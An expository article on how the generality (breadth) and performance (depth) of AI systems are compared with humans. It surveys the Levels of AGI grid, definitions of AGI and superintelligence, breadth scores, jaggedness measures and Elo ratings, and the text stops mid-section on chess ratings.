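# Depth and breadth of machine intelligence relative to humans

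## Breadth and depth as separate measures of machine intelligence

Researchers compare machines with humans on two measures. Breadth, also called generality, is the range of different tasks a system can do at some stated standard. Depth, also called performance, is how well it does a given task compared with humans. The chess program Stockfish has great depth but almost no breadth, because it beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is closer to the reverse. It writes essays, fixes code, translates and answers questions about law or medicine, but the quality varies widely between tasks and even within one task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a correct answer to one prompt, then a confident wrong answer to a prompt that looks much the same. Some systems beat every human at certain tasks and do worse than ordinary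 people at others, an unevenness usually called jaggedness.

Depth can only be measured against a specified reference group of humans, which might be all adults, adults with the relevant skill, the single best person alive, or a large team. A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms every individual human at it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system at about human level on most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the details. Superintelligence (ASI) is a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it requires both breadth and depth.

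### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to separate breadth from depth is "Levels of AGI" (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. They reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and found that some required generality without setting any particular standard of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for instance, had argued that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGIs because they could discuss almost anything and attempt a huge range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct has breadth without enough depth.

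Morris and colleagues drew a grid with depth in the rows and breadth in the columns, and placed existing systems in the cells. They published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and have since revised it slightly. The placements are as of September 2023.

| Level and depth required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
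|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with humans in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code | None |
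| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman: better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach that level on most tasks. A system that is superhuman at 30 tasks out of 100 and no better than a beginner at the other 70 therefore stays at level 1. This is why ChatGPT is in effect rated twice, as a level 1 general system and as a level 2 narrow system for short essays and simple code.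 Morris and colleagues didn't specify the list of tasks or the share a system must pass, although they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%.

The general column is out of date. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They use the "Competent" row as their threshold for AGI and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives, which follows almost directly from the floor rule.

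Later accounts misreport the grid in places. The grid puts AlphaGo one level below superhuman, alongside Deep Blue, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports it as superhuman, possibly by confusion with its successor AlphaZero. The paper also calls level 4 "virtuoso", which was its name before it was changed to "Exceptional". These are minor points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) makes a more serious error. Morris and colleagues classed the language models of the day as Emerging AGI, a cell meant to show that a system can have a lot of breadth with little depth, but the paper says they classed them as competent narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI".

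The grid has some inconsistencies of its own. Row 0 isn't really a level of performance. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton said in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) that a calculator is "much 'smarter' than humans" at arithmetic and much less capable at higher mathematics, but the grid puts it at the bottom because it isn't AI. Morris and colleagues also rate DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared them with the work of people who can draw, which is a much harder test. They do call the placements approximate.

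The two columns are also coarse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have proposed five degrees of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Other researchers have changed what the depth axis measures. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, adapts the scheme of Morris and colleagues but uses depth to mean how far the agent can work without human help. Morris and colleagues call this autonomy and give it a separate scale, since people may choose to use even a very capable system only as a tool.

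### What "human-level" leaves out

Calling a system "human-level" can mean that it matches a good professional at one job or a typical person at nearly everything. The first is narrow ability, which various programs have had for decades, and the second is AGI.

The phrase also leaves the reference group unstated, and the choice of group can move a system's rating from one end of the scale to the other. For example, a program might translate Finnish into English worse than nine out of ten professional Finnish translators. It would be at the 10th percentile of that group, too low even for "Competent", but above the 99th percentile of all adults in the world, because hardly any of them know Finnish.

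Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare machines with. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind compare a system with adults skilled at each task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at level 4, near the top of their scale.

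In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test applied several such definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under definitions that place a system at one of several capability levels, those that borrow from human psychometrics, and those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that the systems had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts shouldn't carry much weight, but the differences between them are what one would expect, because "many tasks" is a weaker condition than "most tasks" and performing familiar tasks differs from learning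 new ones.

Some critics want to drop the human comparison. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no standard human to compare with, and that humans aren't general either, since they fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. "Human-level" would then be a sociological comparison rather than a definition. This objection seems right about the term on its own, but wrong about comparisons that name a task and a group of people. In Burnell and colleagues' procedure, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the system, under the same conditions and with the same tools, and the system's score is the percentage of people it beats. They do this separately for ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plot the results as a profile, so that a weakness in one stays visible next to a strength in another.

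Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, draw a more practical conclusion from the same doubts. They would give up generality as a goal and aim for specialised systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Their proposal still includes breadth, but as the range of things a system could learn to do rather than the range it can do now.

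### Two readings of superintelligence

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Marcus quotes the passage in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name.

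Good's sentence already contains a breadth (all intellectual activities), a depth (far surpass) and a reference group (any one man). Morris and colleagues keep his reference group. Their ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level no individual human can match, and it may also do things humans can't do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and talking with animals.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for ASI, which must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably outperform them and work at least ten times faster. Even ten thousand people would put in 100,000 years of work over that decade, equivalent to 2,500 forty-year careers. A system slightly better than the best human at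 everything would be superintelligent under Morris and colleagues' definition but could fall far short of this one.

The definition limits humans to the tools of 2010 because humans become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the comparison would have no stable standard, since experts given enough time could build an ASI and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result. They dropped the idea, partly because that standard might be much higher still.

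*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts the group reading into a formula. For each family of tasks $F_i$, take the agent's average quality $q_A$, subtract the average quality $q_H$ of an ensemble of experts, and divide by the standard error of the difference:

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}$$

The agent passes a family if $m$ meets a threshold, such as 2, and its coverage $\Gamma$ is the share of families it passes. (The full definition also requires sustained self-improvement.) Breadth and depth usefully have separate symbols, but $m$ is an unreliable measure of depth. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so four times as many tasks of the same kind would roughly double $m$ with no change in the agent. A high $m$ therefore means the agent is almost certainly better than the experts, but not necessarily far better.

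### Depth in one field and claims of arrival

In 2026 several people announced that superintelligence had arrived, usually citing mathematics. In May the newsletter article *First ASI indicators achieved* (lifearchitect, 2026) declared "ASI territory" after an OpenAI model produced a new proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib have verified the proof. On 22 November Elon Musk wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", but *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) pointed out that he named no model and gave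 no specific evidence.

The proof is extraordinary evidence of depth, even allowing for the human co-author. Generations of mathematicians had failed at the problem, so on this one task the result is comparable to what a whole field could do. Claiming superintelligence requires a further argument about breadth, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made one. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports his view that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every major academic field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so what still separates AI from the best humans in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

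This treats difficulty as a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest tasks can also do all the easier ones. The narrow column of the grid contains many counterexamples. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists but can't write a sentence. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the inference is less flawed for Claude than for AlphaFold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a more careful version of the inference in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including AI research itself. This is a big claim, but it doesn't cover work that nobody knows how to test.

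Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, answered Musk by pointing to the missing breadth. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. One user objected that the teenager had had 17 years of training. A more basic problem with the example is that driving is partly a physical skill, and Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills for AGI or ASI. Genewein and colleagues ask for "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", which, read literally, includes driving. So Musk and LeCun could agree about what every existing system can do and still disagree about whether the word applies.

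It is more useful to measure a system's breadth, its depth, and the growth of its depth separately. Breadth can be measured by counting the tasks on which the system meets one fixed standard. Measuring depth requires a scale for a single task that continues past the best human, which percentiles can't provide because they stop at 100. Growth can be measured by comparing results on that same scale at different dates. The Levels of AGI grid helps somewhat with measuring breadth, and depth up to the human maximum, but it can't measure growth beyond that point because the 2023 version of Stockfish and any stronger engine that follows it belong in the same cell.

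## How breadth is measured and where general systems fall short

A claim about a system's breadth summarizes its results on many tasks. Whoever makes the claim has to choose the tasks, score the system on each one and combine the scores. Different ways of combining the same scores can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Averages, minimums and thresholds

Suppose two systems take tests in ten domains, with scores from 0 to 100. System A gets 100 in seven domains and 0 in the other three. System B gets 70 in all ten.

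| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |
| Share of domains at 50 or above | 70% | 100% |
| Share of domains at 80 or above | 70% | 0% |

Systems A and B have the same average because a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another. But System A would be excellent for work within its seven domains and useless for any job that needs one of the other three, while System B could make a passable attempt at everything. The minimum reflects this difference but leaves out the other nine scores. If a system scored 10 in every domain and then improved to 100 in nine of them, its minimum would still be 10.

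The share of domains in which a system scores above a threshold most closely matches the idea of breadth as the range of tasks a system can do at a stated standard. The Levels of AGI grid uses this kind of measure when it requires a certain percentile on most tasks. The result depends on the threshold, since System B is broader at a threshold of 50 but System A is broader at 80.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as members of one family, the generalized means:

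$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and low scores count for more as $p$ falls. The limit at $p = 0$ is the geometric mean, $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. If System A scored 10 rather than 0 in its three weak domains, the four results, in that order, would be 73, 50, 27 and 10. System B gets 70 in each case. The right $p$ depends on whether the work at hand needs all the domains at once.

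The list of domains matters as much as the formula. Someone who split each of System A's seven strong domains into two would raise its average from 70 to 82 without changing the system. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of list. Lists of mental abilities from psychology have only ten to twenty entries, but a machine that passes tests of those abilities may not do well at real work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but far longer. The US occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. A list can also be drawn from the tasks that people actually give to AI systems, but those tasks change with the economy and lag behind what the systems can do.

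### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a list by including every task that a computer can simulate. They published this score for an agent $\pi$ in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each $\mu$ is an environment, a small world with a rule for giving out rewards, so it amounts to a task. $E$ is the set of all computable environments. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight about a thousand times smaller. The weights also keep the sum finite, although it has infinitely many terms.

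Nobody can compute this score, because nobody can compute $K$ in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that generates an environment would require knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Even if $K$ were known, there would be infinitely many environments to test.

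The score doesn't fully avoid the problem of choosing tasks either, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for chess would give chess a much larger weight, so the choice of language affects how much each task counts.

Genewein and colleagues use the score to guide theory, not to measure systems. It supports their view that intelligence is a continuum, with human-level AGI and superintelligence at different points along it. AIXI, an agent that by definition achieves the highest possible score, is at the far end. Like the score, AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approach it. Because AIXI is a learning method, the fair comparison is with the whole procedure for building and training a language model, assessed over a lifetime of learning, rather than with a single trained model.

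The weighting is awkward for measuring breadth because it favours tasks with short descriptions, which aren't necessarily the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, although a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The score is also a kind of average, so a system can score highly and still have serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues accept that a real system's abilities may be jagged even where its score rises smoothly with computing power.

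### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) take a simpler approach and describe generality in words. They object to the split between "narrow" and "general" in the Levels of AGI because generality comes in degrees, and forecasts of an agent's impact must account for how general it is. They propose five levels above zero and rate four systems.

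| Level | What the agent can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 Single speciality | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in different domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
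| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 Fully general | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The finer scale separates a Go program from a self-driving car, both of which would be "narrow" in a two-way split. It is less useful for comparing chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same level, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on the other three properties they consider (autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity). G.4 requires success in a majority of domains, but they don't list the domains or set a standard for success in each, so one can't tell whether a newer model has reached it. They also describe the lower levels as requiring mastery, but G.3 and G.4 as requiring only successful operation, so an agent might move up the scale by becoming broader and shallower.

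### A test in ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century of analysing test results. The theory now underlies most clinical intelligence tests. They adapt these tests for machines and score ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, with a total of 100 corresponding to AGI.

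| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
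| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Fast performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total score rose by 30 points between the two models, more than doubling. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of those points, and vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, account for another 10. The number of domains in which the model earned at least half the available points rose from two to five. The lowest domain score stayed the same because neither model could store new long-term memories. Typical questions in that domain test whether the system remembers the name of a person it met yesterday, or the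 ending of a draft novel it read the day before.

Retrieval didn't improve either. Both models could quickly list ideas, but they scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One example question is about the strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

The test measures ability only up to the level of a proficient, well-educated adult. Full marks in mathematics require nothing beyond calculus, so the research-level proofs of 2026 would add no points. This makes the test a good measure of breadth, since great depth in one domain can't hide a gap elsewhere. Its human origins cause some odd results, though. Seven of the ten points for speed go to tasks such as reacting quickly and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 can take in whole books in seconds but scores only 3 out of 10 for speed, with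 one point each for reading, writing and arithmetic.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings would be reasonable, and they warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 points and look nearly complete while being unable to store long-term memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

Fourati shows how much the total depends on the method of averaging. When he applies the generalized means to these results (with a total of 58 for GPT-5 rather than 57), the geometric mean is 0 for GPT-4 and 16 for GPT-5, and the harmonic mean is 0 for both. He then averages the generalized means over all values of $p$ from -1 to 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

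GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 has a 0 among its scores, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing every 0 with one millionth. If he used one thousandth instead, GPT-5's result would double to about 31. He also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are.

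The geometric mean better shows the effect of fixing a single weakness. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage. On the scores in the table, its average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. If a job needs all ten abilities, improving the worst one helps far more than improving the others.

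A year later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from the same table. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, so its 57 points reflect where general systems stood in 2025 and probably understate the best systems of late 2026.

### Whether abilities rise together

A few tests would be enough to estimate a system's breadth if all its abilities rose together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, the standard way to look for such a pattern, takes the results of many test-takers on many tests and checks whether a few underlying factors can account for the correlations between scores on different tests.

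AI models show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, that found many abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train a model. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found that their profiles differed in overall level but had broadly the same shape. Language, social cognition, and knowledge of facts and concepts were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

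Models' abilities can improve together without becoming more even. Suppose three successive models score 80, 85 and 90 in language and 20, 25 and 30 in planning. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, yet the gap between them stays at 60 points. The August 2026 profiles fit this pattern, with stronger systems better across the board but still weak in much the same areas.

Factor analysis also misses abilities that no model has. If every model scores 0 for long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. A general factor could then account for nearly all the differences between models even though they all lack an ability that every healthy adult has. The general factor may also arise simply because a company that trains a larger model usually gives it more data about everything.

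Individual abilities don't always follow the overall trend either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Morris and colleagues note an argument that some of them result from how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden jump in the total score.

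### Measuring unevenness

Two systems can have the same average and very different profiles, so Morris, Altman and colleagues propose measuring unevenness separately. Genewein and colleagues cite their paper for the point that the abilities of a particular system may be jagged relative to human intelligence. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

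$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A result of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. They cut off values beyond some limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. Their jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these values across all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

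where $\bar z$ is their average. A model has a $J$ of 0 if it is equally far above or below people on everything. Humans are uneven too, but the index takes the typical human pattern as its baseline and records only departures from it.

One example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
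|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, $z$ = 1.99 | 14.25, $z$ = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, $z$ = -1.02 | 75%, $z$ = 0.47 |
| Average $z$ | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its scores are more even, mainly because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, and two tasks are too few to support a claim about Gemini as a whole.

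The example also uses mismatched reference groups. It compares the models with people who entered a difficult competition in the case of mathematics, but with more ordinary participants in the case of puzzles. Measured against all adults, both models would be much further ahead in mathematics and would look more uneven.

The cut-off also hides differences in performance far above the human level. A model that is 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 30 above them on another has a $J$ of 0, because both values count as 3. AIME has its own limit, since a perfect 15 corresponds to a $z$ of only 2.5. As models reach these limits on more tasks, the index falls towards 0 even if the real differences between each model's abilities are growing.

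### Shortfalls in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of how quickly a gap can narrow. It is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

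The foundation published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model when it selects a move.

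The same model can fall well short of people or nearly match them, depending on the software around it. Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model and measuring the system built around it, and both are legitimate. The 99.9% is more useful for judging whether a product can handle unfamiliar games, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models. The lower score also suggests that Astra's ability to learn in a new environment still depends heavily on help with keeping track of what has happened.

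AI research is a harder case because it has no agreed set of right answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

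Two cases are weak evidence of how often such agents fail, and stronger models have come out since. But the cases show why an average score is a poor guide to whether a system can do a whole job. A system that is excellent at engineering but poor at another necessary part of research could have a respectable average and still produce no acceptable papers. For work like this, a measure closer to the system's lowest score is a better predictor.

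### Why the profile is uneven

One explanation is training data. GPT-5's three best domains in the ten-domain test were general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, all of which people have written a great deal about. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the models' strength in these domains to the quantity of data.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows how an AI's performance could stay uneven as its data grow. In the model's simplest version, the truth is a rough, randomly wandering line, and the AI is given the line's height only at scattered points. It estimates the rest by interpolation, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Scaling up the AI adds points, which shrinks the average gap and the average error. But some gaps remain much wider than others, so the errors don't become more even. Users notice the wide gaps disproportionately because a randomly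 chosen question is more likely to land in one. If the points are random, the gap a question lands in is on average twice as wide as the average gap, no matter how many points there are.

The model is mathematical and isn't evidence about any particular AI, but it plausibly explains why a chatbot can answer one question correctly and fail on a very similar one. It is less convincing as an explanation of weakness across a whole domain. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing, even though the internet has plenty of images and video.

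Another explanation is that developers can train some abilities more effectively than others. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best where a program can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a research result is interesting. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase unevenness by pushing models towards specific goals, while more or different data in the earlier stages might reduce it. They don't test this hypothesis.

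The hypothesis fits much of the pattern. GPT-5 gained 6 points over GPT-4 in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and none for avoiding hallucinations. In the work by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed the engineering, much of which a computer can test, but their overall results didn't satisfy human experts. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored 0 for the kind of memory needed to recall a shopping list from yesterday, which a program could easily check.

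That failure probably comes from a missing mechanism. A person's brain changes with experience, but a language model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this lack of continual learning perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. Developers work around it by placing very long records in the model's context or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because the system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for tasks that accumulate information over days or weeks. They suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience.

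Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support part of this argument. If better context management raises the score by 37 percentage points, then much of the model's difficulty was in keeping track of its experience. The scores also suggest that workarounds can be more effective than Hendrycks and colleagues expected, at least on short enough tasks.

The three explanations probably apply to different gaps, and they imply different remedies. If the systems lack data in their weak domains, developers can collect more. If nobody can check the answers automatically, developers need better ways of judging them. If the systems lack a mechanism for learning, developers would have to change how they build them, because neither more data nor better grading would substitute for that mechanism.

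Whether this unevenness will last is an open question. Morris and colleagues expect it to, but they acknowledge that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. Such a system would need the ability to keep learning, the one domain where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.

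## How to measure performance above the human level

Most measures of ability are designed to compare people with one another, so they become much less useful once a machine outperforms everyone. A measure of depth has to keep rising past that point, and each further increase has to reflect a meaningful difference in ability.

### Where ordinary scales end

Because percentiles stop at 100, a chess engine that scores 55% against the world champion gets the same percentile as one that scores 99%.

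Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it becomes uninformative somewhat before that. Going from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9% both cut errors tenfold, but the first adds 9 percentage points and the second adds only 0.9. Counting errors instead of correct answers helps, but it takes many questions, because a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 answers will usually get a perfect score on a 100-question test.

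Another problem is that human-made answer keys contain errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. A system that is always right scores 97%, while a system that makes the same 30 mistakes as the key and no others scores 100%. Any score above 97% on this test is evidence that the system shares some of the key's errors.

A harder test postpones these problems but doesn't remove them. Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said that by 2024 humans surpassed AI in "very few task categories" (Fortune, 2025). Even if he is right, this only indicates how many categories machines have caught up in, not how far ahead they are.

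### Three ways to exceed people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These forms are useful for sorting the measures that still work above the level of the best human.

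| Measure | What it counts | Form it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Results against opponents | Quality |
| Human-normalised score | Points, relative to a chosen person's score | Quality |
| Speed or cost ratio | Hours or dollars per task | Speed |
| Human-team equivalent | People or person-years needed to match the system | Collective |
| Problems no human had solved | Solutions | Quality, sometimes collective |

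The forms overlap in practice. A chess engine on a faster computer examines more positions before its time runs out, so a pure increase in speed appears as higher-quality play.

### Elo ratings

The Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

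A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so equal players can each expect to average 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent can expect to score 10 times as much, or about 91% of the total. A player rated 800 points higher can expect to score 100 times as much.

In the usual rating scheme, a player's rating changes after each game by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant such as 10. At that value, a player with an expected score of 0.98 gains 0.2 points for a win and drops 9.8 for a loss. Ratings settle when expected scores match actual scores on average.

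According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best engine had a rating of 3558 in July 2020, while the highest human rating on record was Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The engine's lead was 676 points:

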